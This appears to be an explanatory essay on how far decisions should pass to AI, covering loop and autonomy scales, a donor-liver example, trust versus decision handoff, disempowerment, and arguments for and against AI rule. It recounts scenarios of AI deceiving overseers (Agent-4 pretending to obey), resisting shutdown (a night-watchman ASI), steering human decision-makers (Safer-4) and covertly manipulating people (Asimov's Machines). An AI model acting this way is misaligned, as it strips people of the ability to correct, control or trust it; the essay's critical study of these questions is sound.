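# Futures in which AI makes every decision and futures in which humans keep some for themselves

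## What it means for a person to be in or out of a decision

People are passing more of their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about how far this should go. In one possible future, AI systems make every important choice in government, business, medicine and war, and no human takes part. In another, people permanently keep certain choices, called reserved decisions, for themselves, however well a machine could make them. Many arrangements fall between these two. In them, a person still formally approves the decision, but software has done most of the work of reaching it. Much of the argument is about whether to count those as human decisions.

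People on every side of the debate use the phrases "human in the loop", "human control" and "human responsibility", but they mean quite different things by them. Two people can both demand that a human stay in charge of who gets a transplant, for example, and have incompatible ideas of how the hospital should make that decision.

### Loops and levels

The decision loop is the cycle of gathering information, working out the options, choosing one, acting and checking the result, which then informs the next round. A person is *in* the loop when the system needs their approval before each action. A person is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Humans are *out* of the loop when no person takes part.

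Much of the argument over these terms has concerned weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that fires only when a human orders it to, and an on-the-loop weapon as one that picks its own targets under an operator who can override it. Human Rights Watch wanted states to ban "fully autonomous weapons", including any on-the-loop weapon whose operator supervises so little that the human is effectively out of the loop. An operator who can override a weapon may therefore still count as out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch cites, supported fully autonomous weapons, but he also thought that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

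Simmler and Frischknecht's 2021 scale, which appears in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), makes a finer distinction. Humans are "off the loop" when AI acts first and informs them afterwards, and "out of the loop" when it acts without informing them.

The first well-known graded scale is much older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people could work underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They had no machines that could do such work unaided, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefit of automation while the operator kept part of the job. In the condensed form that most later writers reproduce, their ten levels run like this:

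1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the human asks.
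9. The computer acts, and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, the machine acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told about its actions.

Engineers have used the scale to say where automation should stop. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, advises going no further than level 4 for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. At that level, the machine may recommend an option, and a person decides what to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. Its five levels are named after the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer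 who can only watch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses these levels and pairs higher autonomy with stricter governance.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. A designer can make a very capable agent stop and ask for feedback at regular intervals, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job. So people aren't out of the loop just because a machine is better than they are. Somebody has to build or run the machine to work without them, though competition may leave little choice.

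The ten levels are less suited to larger decisions. Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole jobs and organisations. Sheridan later remarked, with some surprise, on how seriously people had taken it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can pick a different level for each stage. For example, a hospital could automate the collection of test results completely and leave the choice of treatment at level 1.

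Johnson and colleagues doubt that this fixes the scale. If whoever supplies the options can also filter them, and the chooser has no other way to learn what the options were, the supplier may hold more power than the chooser. A person at level 3, picking freely from a list of three, may then have less say than a person at level 6 who knows the field and has a veto. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale because he treats automation and human control as separate quantities, and he wants designers to aim for plenty of both.

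### Four questions about one liver

Loops and levels describe who performs which step, but at least four separate questions also matter for human control. Who has the legal authority to decide? Whose judgement determines the result? Who answers for it afterwards? Can people take the decision back if they come to regret giving it away? These questions are easy to merge because in ordinary life one person is often the answer to the first three, and the fourth rarely comes up. For example, a judge has the authority to pass sentence, uses her own judgement and answers for the sentence on appeal.

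A person or body has *formal responsibility* for a decision when it has the legal authority to make the decision and is accountable for it, regardless of whose judgement produced it. A person has *effective control* when their own judgement changes what happens.

In an invented case, simpler than real transplant practice, a hospital has one donor liver and three compatible patients. One is the sickest, one would probably live longest with the transplant, and one has waited longest. The liver will keep for only hours, so somebody or something must choose a recipient today.

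In the simplest arrangement, a transplant physician reads three patients' files and chooses who gets the liver. Software could estimate how long each patient would live with and without the transplant, leaving the choice to her. It could instead name one patient and wait for her to confirm, or offer the liver to that patient's surgical team after ten minutes unless she stops it. She could also lose the power to stop it but keep her name on the record, so that she faces the inquiry and the lawsuit if the choice was bad. Finally, her name could be removed as well, and other software could handle the complaints.

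| Arrangement | Who has legal authority? | Whose judgement determines the result? | Who answers for it? | Can people take the decision back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The physician | The physician's | The physician | They never gave it away |
| AI advises | The physician | The physician's, so far as she can check the advice | The physician | Yes; she can ignore the software |
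| AI proposes, a person approves | The physician | The AI's, unless she studies the case herself | The physician | Yes, while staff can still rank patients unaided |
| AI acts, a person can veto | The AI, by standing permission; the physician keeps a veto | The AI's, unless she steps in within ten minutes | The physician | Yes, if the hospital withdraws permission and staff still have the skill |
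| AI acts, a person only answers for it | The AI, by standing permission | The AI's | The physician | The hospital can, on the same conditions; she cannot |
| AI acts, no human has a part | The AI | The AI's | Nobody | Only if some outside body keeps both the power and the skill |

The row in which AI proposes and a person approves is the hardest to interpret. Formally, it differs from the row above only in the judgement column, and that column depends on how the physician reviews the cases. She has effective control if she reads the files, sometimes disagrees, and a different patient gets the liver as a result. If she has forty such cases a day and confirms them all, she has formal responsibility but little effective control. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

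The table also shows why "sole responsibility" is ambiguous. Suppose a law gives the physician sole responsibility for allocating livers. If this means exclusive authority, no other person or system may make the choice, and the last three rows are illegal. If it means sole accountability, only she faces the consequences, and every row but the last complies, including the one in which she learns of the allocation after the operation. A politician could therefore promise that humans will always bear sole responsibility for such choices, and either hospital would satisfy the promise.

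The developer benjosaur builds AI tools for government, where legal guidance bars officials from delegating decision-making to AI. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur points out that this requires more than having an accountable human. Otherwise an official could comply by leaving the decisions to the machine and being "happy to take the blame".

Having nobody to blame also causes problems. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon and found every option unsatisfactory, because it would be hard and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and no court can punish a robot. Naming one person in advance gives the victims a defendant, but that person must answer for an act they could not affect and still has no influence over the next case.

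Reversal here means ending the arrangement, since no one can give back a particular liver. How hard an arrangement is to end does not depend only on its place in the table. A hospital might run the fully automatic system as a one-month trial, with experienced physicians standing by, and end it with a phone call. Another might require human approval for thirty years, by which time none of its physicians has ever ranked patients without the software. The second hospital may find it much harder to go back, even though it kept a human in the loop.

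### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

The liver case is one decision in one hospital. The larger worry, or hope for some, is a handover (also called a "handoff"), in which humans give AI lasting control of society's most important decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, posted for comment in March 2026, distinguishes two types.

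In a *trust handoff*, people rely on AI systems not to betray them, even though the systems could do so successfully if they chose to. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the actual decisions, even if a human technically remains in the loop and approves whatever they recommend. Either can occur without the other, and both can be small or large.

Kokotajlo uses programming to illustrate small handoffs of trust and of decisions. A programmer makes a small trust handoff by letting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write most of a codebase. Claude could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice, but it probably didn't, so the programmer carries on. The same programmer then makes a small decision handoff by no longer choosing file structures and other technical details. They state a broad goal and press tab to accept each suggestion unless it looks crazy at a two-second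 glance.

For his large examples he uses AI 2027, a fictional forecast that he and several colleagues published in 2025. By September 2027 in that story, a leading American company called OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI system running as hundreds of thousands of copies. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, handles the company's network security and is about to design its own successor. Its managers still give the orders, and it appears to obey them. But if it is only pretending, Agent-4 and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. The managers have handed off trust on an enormous scale while still making many of the decisions.

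An analogy in the same draft explains why a person might trust an AI and still not want it to decide. The board of a charity is hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and scheme to become impossible to fire. Another would never do so and would obey every instruction, but has a different philosophy, is more willing to take risks, and would lead the charity in a direction the board does not want. Honesty and obedience are enough for a trust handoff to go well, but a decision handoff also needs an AI whose aims match those of the people it decides for. Researchers call an AI *aligned* when its aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, and the analogy suggests that an AI can be only partly aligned.

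The large decision handoff involves a body called the Oversight Committee, which is the clearest published example of formal responsibility without effective control. In one of the story's two endings, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Any change to the rules that govern the AI's conduct requires the full committee's approval, and every member can read the logs of every conversation with the AI. On paper this is strong oversight, stronger than anything in the donor-liver table.

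By the spring of 2028 OpenBrain's system is Safer-4, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. American and Chinese delegations meet in June, but the AIs on each side steer the talks. In July Safer-4 works out a treaty directly with its Chinese counterpart and reports back, and the Americans agree to it. In Kokotajlo's later account, the committee had learned that objecting only wasted time, because Safer-4 would patiently explain why its members were wrong and they would come round. On the four questions, the committee has the authority and answers for the result, but the judgement is Safer-4's. Reversal has also become difficult, because the treaty calls for new chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI, and the AI that the two systems design together will put enforcing the treaty above any later order.

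In the 2026 draft, Kokotajlo reads the committee as powerless. The original text of AI 2027 is less bleak. There the committee holds the "hard power", and it is unclear whether its members will share that power or keep it. A few months before the treaty, the AI at the time set out three strategies towards China, and the President, after consulting the committee, chose to race for victory. These people could choose, but by July they no longer saw any reason to disagree with the AI. The story does not settle whether someone whom a wiser adviser persuades every time has lost control or merely received excellent advice, but the treaty would have been the same without the committee.

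Readers of the draft objected to its terms, and one found both kinds of handoff vague. This reader gave the example of a company whose employees could wreck it if they all decided to. The shareholders spend little time watching the employees, yet nobody describes them as having handed off trust to the staff. The company is safe because the incentives run strongly against wrecking it and the employees do not act as one. The reader also complained that without a clear line between handoff and its absence, no one could show that a forecast of when handoff will happen was wrong. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists, what checks and balances surround the AI, and whether one system holds power or many competing ones do. A member of the group behind the draft liked the analogy and admitted to some dissatisfaction with the terms. This member agreed that they were hard to measure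 but denied that they were untestable.

The story partly supports the critic. In the ending with the Oversight Committee, humans become suspicious of Agent-4, cut the link through which its copies share thoughts, catch it lying and shut it down. If they could still do that in the autumn, the trust handoff in September was a matter of probability rather than a line that people had crossed. Decision handoff seems somewhat easier to measure. A hospital can at least count how often its physicians overrule the software and how often the liver then goes to someone else, though a low count might mean either that the physicians have stopped thinking or that the software is good.

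Another reader asked whether a president who makes every decision personally, but relies on briefings written by Agent-4, has in effect handed off those decisions. The reader proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for handing over one's beliefs rather than one's choices. This fits Johnson and colleagues' observation about filtered options, and benjosaur gives an everyday example. A government asks the public about a proposed law, AI sorts the many replies into themes and summarises them, and a minister then makes the "final" decision. But the same replies can be summarised correctly in several ways, each with its own slant, and the summary determines which policies seem reasonable. On this view, the row of the table in which AI only advises is less safe than it looks. How much less depends on whether the physician or minister has another way to find out what the software left out.

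### When delegation becomes disempowerment

Delegation is not sinister in itself. People constantly delegate to doctors, pilots, civil servants and calculators, and would get little done otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the outcome to fear more narrowly, as *permanent disempowerment*, in which humanity loses both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary transfer of control, even a large one. People can keep their influence without supervising every action if working institutions let them set the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates.

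People could be numerous, healthy and rich and still meet the definition. They might get there through a long series of delegations that seem sensible, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep formal authority after losing the influence that once went with it, which is the Oversight Committee's problem on a larger scale.

They use two quantities to distinguish humans' current influence from their prospects of keeping it. The first, *H*, is how much effective influence humans have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong. The second, *Q*, is the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of influence once some hazardous process, such as mass delegation to AI, is under way. Neither has a calibrated scale, but they separate two things that talk of "losing control" tends to blur. A country that lets AI run its ministries for five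 years, under a law that its citizens can repeal and with trained officials in reserve, has a low *H* and perhaps a high *Q*. If people still decide most things but are about to install systems that nobody will be able to remove, their country has a high *H* and perhaps a low *Q*. A low *Q* is still a forecast, and showing that disempowerment has become permanent requires explaining why every realistic way for humans to regain influence has closed.

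*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a response to Kokotajlo's distinction, suggests that AIs may return decisions to humans after a handover, a step known as handback. It argues that this is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime, since a handback requires someone to take the decisions back.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the definition leaves open how influence is spread among people. If the Oversight Committee used its control of the AI to end democracy, between ten and twenty people would have much effective control and everyone else would have none. *H* would not be zero, because some humans would still have influence. Whether to call humanity disempowered would depend on whose influence one was trying to protect.

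## The case for letting AI make the important decisions

Some people who expect humans to lose control of society's most important decisions think this could turn out well, as long as the right AI takes over. Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, defended that position in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, summarises the essay's central distinction between two views that critics tend to lump together. *Successionism* is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests. *Handoverism* is the view that human interests come first and that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

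Successionism has open defenders. Ginevra Davis, in her essay "The Silicon Man" for the magazine *Arena*, proposes that building a superintelligent successor may be humanity's purpose. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Davis as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are "an intermediary step", a kind of bootloader. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing left to do. If Davis is right, humans would have fulfilled their purpose even if AI displaced or outlived them.

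Others reach the same conclusion through ethics. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists who expect AIs to become our moral superiors and therefore think it wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Samuel's definition but argues that the term obscures too much, because many technologists who reject successionism still want our biological species to give way to transformed versions of themselves, either merged with machines or living as uploaded minds. This disagreement is a problem for handoverism too, since an AI that puts "human interests" first would have to decide between humans who want to stay as they are and those who want to become something else when their interests conflict.

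### Government as a service

In his case for handover, Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, and people may automate services. Someone who rides a driverless train doesn't usually feel disenfranchised. If software assessed taxes more fairly than officials do, most taxpayers would probably be glad, and a supporter of handover can then ask whether the same is true of judges, generals and finance ministers. Anyone who would automate some of these jobs but not others has to explain what makes the others different.

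One possible difference between a train service and a government is that train passengers pick their destination and can take the bus instead. A state decides which services to provide, who pays for them and whom to lock up for refusing, and its citizens can't easily leave. Automation is therefore easier to justify for carrying out decisions than for choosing aims. A handoverist who argues from driverless trains to government by AI also needs a reason to think that AI would choose better aims, or a way for people to go on choosing them.

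Alexander describes five forms a handover could take: the Kemalist AI, President Claude, the Parliament of Angels, the Night Watchman and God. Parekh shows them in that order as stops on a slider that starts at today's human government. The first three names recall human institutions, which give some idea of what people might keep under each.

Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. Several times in the twentieth century it forced out elected governments and later returned power to civilians. A Kemalist AI, modeled on that army, would leave people their elections, laws and budgets and step in only when a government threatened the basic order. People would lose the power to change that order, and the AI would judge when someone had threatened it.

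The name President Claude suggests a single AI as head of state. Presidents with executive power appoint ministers, conduct foreign policy and command the armed forces. If an AI held such an office and nothing else changed, people would still elect the legislature, write the laws and sit as judges, and they might choose someone else at the next election.

A Parliament of Angels suggests many AIs making law together. Lawmaking covers taxes and the rules for elections, so how much humans still decided would depend heavily on who picked the AIs. If each voter could appoint and dismiss one, the result would resemble representative democracy with better representatives. If the AIs chose their own successors, people would decide only what the law left to them.

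The Night Watchman comes surprisingly late in the order. A night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, does little more than protect people from violence and theft, so an AI version should leave humans more decisions than an AI parliament would. A separate proposal under the same name, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, suggests why it could still involve a very large transfer of power. An alignment researcher wrote it after a week at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A leading power, or several together, would build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the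 weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still deal with ordinary murders. People would decide nearly everything else, including whether to form a world government, and a consensus of the major powers could amend the AI's duties or retire it.

The same AI would also block or audit rival superintelligences, resist any attempt to shut it down outside the agreed procedure, stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, and prevent extortion in negotiations. Somebody has to judge what counts as extortion or as too early, and the proposal would either give unclear cases to a panel of humans or AIs or tell the AI to work out what bargain between the powers would be fair. A guard meant to have a narrow job would then rule on some of the most contested questions in world politics, and no army could defy it. Retiring it would take a consensus, so a single major power could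 keep it in place.

The last proposal, God, puts no limits on what the AI may decide. Once people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo quotes him as saying he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", and she reads him, with some hesitation, as favouring this version. Humans would have no guaranteed right to make any decisions, though they might still make a great many, because an AI that cared about people could well conclude that they are happier running their own towns. It could also reverse that decision later.

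In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines run the world economy. When small errors appear in their work, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that the Machines are making them on purpose to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, because humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines. The world's chief official finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since "for all time, all conflicts are finally evitable". Humans still hold their offices, but nobody asked them whether they wanted the arrangement.

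### Virtue, competence and speed

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which opens with Calvin's exchange with the official, gives the fullest argument for why humans should want a handover. It argues that people should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about moral questions and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intellectual competence and speed.

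He points out that every human virtue is limited, because evolution shaped people without regard to morality. Developers can build an AI with moral aims in mind, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. He thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would. He says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but he suspects that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

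His evidence about present systems is mostly that they talk well. An AI that gives a wise answer about a war hasn't had to conduct one, with rivals trying to deceive it and nobody able to dismiss it. His claim about future systems is more ambitious, but it depends on developers being able to instil whatever virtues they choose. Developers who could do that would already have solved most of the alignment problem. If they can't, they may end up with an AI that only sounds virtuous.

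Competence is harder to dispute, since a superintelligence has it by definition. Bentham's Bulldog lists some problems a superintelligence might have to solve: dividing up the resources of space so that rivals don't waste them on competition, stopping small groups from using future technology to destroy whole civilisations, and managing the dangers of superintelligence itself. Few people would expect a human government to do these things unaided. But an AI's ability to predict which of two treaties will hold doesn't establish which one people should want.

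The argument from speed is that rapid technological progress will force many hard choices in a short time, some of them faster than any human could make them. This is a good reason to delegate some decisions, but it doesn't obviously justify giving AI lasting control. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, but people worked out the rule slowly in advance and can change it later. Speed would leave humans with no role only if the rules themselves needed rewriting faster than people could think and nobody could slow the technology down. Bentham's Bulldog expects something like that, because AI systems get harder to manage as they grow more complex.

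He imagines humanity giving up power without a ceremony. AIs might take on more and more decisions because they are better at making them, and people might grant them political rights, after which there would be enough AIs to outvote humans. Or rival groups, each confident that its own morality is correct, might agree to let AI settle the matter. He compares this with voters handing decisions to elected representatives and each generation handing the world to the next, which people already accept.

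Neither comparison fits perfectly. Voters can dismiss their representatives after a few years, which is largely why handing over power to them is safe. Each generation gives way because it grows old and dies, whereas humans would still be around after a handover to AI and might want their decisions back. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this. If handover comes early, he would like a legal process for humans to retake control, similar to a constitutional convention.

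### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AIs should meet before people let them make most critical decisions, and he would not put today's AI in charge of the world.

| Condition | What it requires | How people might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AIs have no hidden motive to scheme | See whether they behave well when they could get away with misbehaving; inspect their inner workings |
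| Philosophical aptitude | They want to find moral truths, and sometimes hold views that people don't | Ask professional philosophers to compare them with the best humans; design benchmarks |
| No lock-in | They change their values in response to evidence, and don't fix their present ones in place | Ask them about the risk, which he says already concerns current models more than it does most people |
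| Coherence | Their preferences stay stable and change only for good reasons | Watch their choices over time |
| Intelligence | They are able enough for each decision, and immensely superior to humans before they take on most decisions | Compare their abilities with people's |
| Testing | They have made good low-stakes decisions before they do any large-scale planning | Let them run a company, then consult them on high-stakes decisions for a period |

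These are demanding standards, and a handover that met all six would be far safer than one that happened gradually without a plan. But it would be hard to tell whether an AI met them, because alignment, unlike intelligence, isn't fairly easy to measure. An AI that planned to betray people after the handover would have every reason to run the company honestly beforehand, so a good record under supervision doesn't show how it would behave unsupervised. The remaining option is to inspect the AI's inner workings to find its motives. Bentham's Bulldog expects techniques for doing this to improve until people can eventually know whether an AI is aligned.

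Another, blunter reason he gives for confidence is that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. This may be right, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide before then. Survival wouldn't prove much either, since an AI could refrain from killing everyone without sharing people's aims.

Philosophical aptitude is even harder to check. A weak chess player can see that a program is stronger because it wins, but ethics has no comparable test. Philosophers can judge whether an AI argues well, but they disagree about the questions it would have to answer. If an AI reflected for a year and reported that nearly everyone was wrong about something important, people might not be able to tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog says that they should ask the AI which it is, once they have some assurance of its philosophical ability.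 His answer depends on how they get that assurance, which he leaves to a later essay. He admits that building such an AI is a difficult technical problem, but thinks that even an upgraded Claude that hadn't solved ethics would improve on human rule.

The same difficulty affects coherence and the ban on lock-in. He wants AIs whose values change for good reasons and otherwise stay the same. To check this, people would need to recognise good reasons, including ones that had never persuaded a human.

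He also allows an exception to the first condition. People shouldn't hand over until they are sure of alignment, he writes, "or unless the alternative is worse". In a crisis, somebody can always say that the alternative is worse. A government that feared losing a war to a rival's AI might skip all six conditions and sincerely believe it was following his advice.

Companies and governments would have strong reasons to build an AI that served them while appearing to serve everyone. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the AIs, or strict limits on who may build influential ones. Governments could also require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, with outside investigators checking for collusion. Requiring agreement would give some protection against a single company's bias, but less against mistakes that all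 three models share, which are a real possibility when their makers train them on much the same human writing.

### What the AI would aim at

If there are objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to find them and act on them, however strange they look. If there are none, he wants a compromise among the moral views that people would hold after ideal reflection. He describes this compromise as a parliament. Suppose that, after such reflection, half of humanity would want the greatest total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeded some set level. The AI would decide as if these groups held 50%, 30% and 20% of the seats.

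The division of seats doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The first group, with exactly half the seats, could block any plan but couldn't pass one without help, and the same is true of the other two groups combined. The AI's decisions would depend on the rules for breaking ties and striking bargains, and somebody would have to choose those rules too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, had made a related proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. For a similar purpose, Bentham's Bulldog uses the example of someone who is about to drink a liquid without knowing that it contains poison. They want to drink it but wouldn't if they knew more, and most people would say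 that this gives them a reason to stop. An AI that knocked the glass away would overrule the person's choice but serve their wishes.

The poison case is easy because the drinker's basic aim, staying alive, never changes, but reflection on a moral question might change the aim itself. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) doubts that such reflection leads to an answer an AI could find. He describes every person, and every group, as a coalition of wills competing for control, so nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand over to an AI. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible for the same reason. A permanent settlement between all these wills would create permanent losers, and Zhou thinks they would be right to reject it.

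Yudkowsky's condition that wishes must agree partly answers this objection, because the AI has no instruction to act on where they conflict. But if Zhou is right about how deep the conflicts go, an AI that respected the condition would leave a great deal for people to settle themselves. A handoverist could also reply that alignment needn't be perfect, since no human government is perfectly aligned with its citizens either, and that the fair comparison is with the rulers we have. That seems right for an AI president whom voters can remove, but it is less convincing for God, because a modest mismatch that nobody can correct may last for a very long time.

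### Whether advice would be enough

A more cautious plan would keep humans in charge and give them superb AI advisers. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that there should be such a period, but he doesn't think it will last. In chess, a human working with an engine could once beat a stronger engine, and he expects the same in government. But once AI judgement is better than human judgement, the AI will usually be right when the two conflict. A human veto will then do more harm than good, just as Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves.

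He also argues that people would probably ignore the most important advice because it would be the most unwelcome. They already accept the moral improvements they find easy, so their remaining errors are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. He gives the suffering of wild animals as an example and invites readers who don't care about it to supply their own. People who become convinced that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour, and he sees no reason why a machine's advice would move them more.

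The chess comparison is strongest where everyone agrees on the goal, as Carlsen and the beginner do when they both want to win. In the case of the donor liver, an AI might predict far better than any physician how long each patient would live, but a hospital could accept those predictions and still favour the sickest patient over the one with most years to gain, because it has a different aim. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a wise AI would choose better aims too, so the argument again depends on the AI's philosophical aptitude, which is hard to check.

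A veto can also protect against rare disasters. Imagine a hundred disagreements between an AI and a human official, in which the AI is right 95 times. If the official always prevailed, people would lose 95 good decisions to avoid 5 bad ones. That would be a worse result if all the decisions mattered equally, but it could be a better one if one of the five would have been an irreversible disaster. The official might also block the one action that would have prevented a disaster. A veto that covered only irreversible steps would keep much of the protection while blocking fewer good decisions, though it would still apply to some of the decisions that Bentham's Bulldog most wants AI to make.

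Bentham's Bulldog and AI 2027 also differ on how people would treat a superintelligent adviser. He expects them to ignore unwelcome advice, whereas the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 gives in to Safer-4 every time. If the forecast is nearer the truth, giving AI formal authority would change few decisions, because people would follow its advice anyway. If Bentham's Bulldog is right, authority would make an enormous difference, and people would be handing it over knowing that the AI would use it against their wishes. He accepts that, partly because he believes that most of the future's value depends on it. As a compromise, he would let humans keep control of the solar system while AIs direct the resources beyond it. This position is some way from handoverism as Alexander defines it, which puts human interests first.

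### Who holds the view

Supporters of handover range from people who look forward to it to people who see no alternative. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying, which he feared most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls handover unwanted and a poor solution, but finds every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. Someone who shares his assessment but expects superintelligence to be built anyway may reluctantly accept handover.

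Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as Parekh reports, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. She based these figures on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. She didn't take a random sample or ask everyone the same question, and people willing to discuss the end of human rule with a newly arrived writer may not be typical of their field. "Some version" also includes both people who welcome handover and people who are resigned to it.

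Connor Williams (2026) overstates her estimate in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. He cites her as finding that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community "supports" handover, which would be a much stronger result. Williams also describes the view as mainstream among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and extremely unpopular with the general public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that he or the company supports handover.

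## The case for keeping some decisions human for good

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, whether or not computers could do them. He was rejecting the assumption behind the case for handover, that whoever would decide best should decide, long before any computer was capable enough to test it.

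Weizenbaum had been alarmed by his own program, ELIZA, which he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists hoped that such programs would soon treat patients, and it appalled him that they could see therapy as something a program could do.

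### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write down as rules. Choosing takes judgement, because a person can choose between things that have no common unit of measurement, such as loyalty to a friend and duty to a client.

The donor-liver case involves both deciding and choosing. Suppose the hospital scores patients from 0 to 100 for urgency and for the years of life they would gain. The sickest patient scores 90 for urgency and 30 for years gained, and the one who would live longest scores 50 and 80. If urgency counts for 60% of the total and years gained for 40%, the sickest patient ranks first, by 66 to 62. With the weights swapped, the other patient ranks first, by 68 to 54. The hospital is deciding when it calculates the totals and choosing when it sets the weights, which no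 further medical data will determine.

The distinction is easy to miss with present-day AI because nobody has to write any weights down. If a language model reads the files and names a patient, its answer implies some balance between urgency and years of life. A hospital that accepts the answer may not notice that it has let the model choose that balance.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we could not tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Joseph Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of them might be correct. But he thought computers would always reach them on grounds that no human being should accept, because human understanding comes from having a body and growing up among other people.

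He also argued, more cautiously, that people ought not yet to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. This argument would no longer hold if an AI were wise enough, but the objection about grounds would still apply, however good the machine's decisions were.

That objection is hard to defend on Weizenbaum's terms alone. Judges routinely sentence people whose lives are nothing like their own. A defendant who would get four years from a tired judge and a fairer two from a machine may not care that the machine has never lived a human life. Keeping sentencing human in that case requires a reason beyond the quality of the sentence.

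### What the statements of 2026 reserve

In the autumn of 2026, several companies and public figures promised or demanded that people keep control over AI. They used similar words but reserved quite different things for humans.

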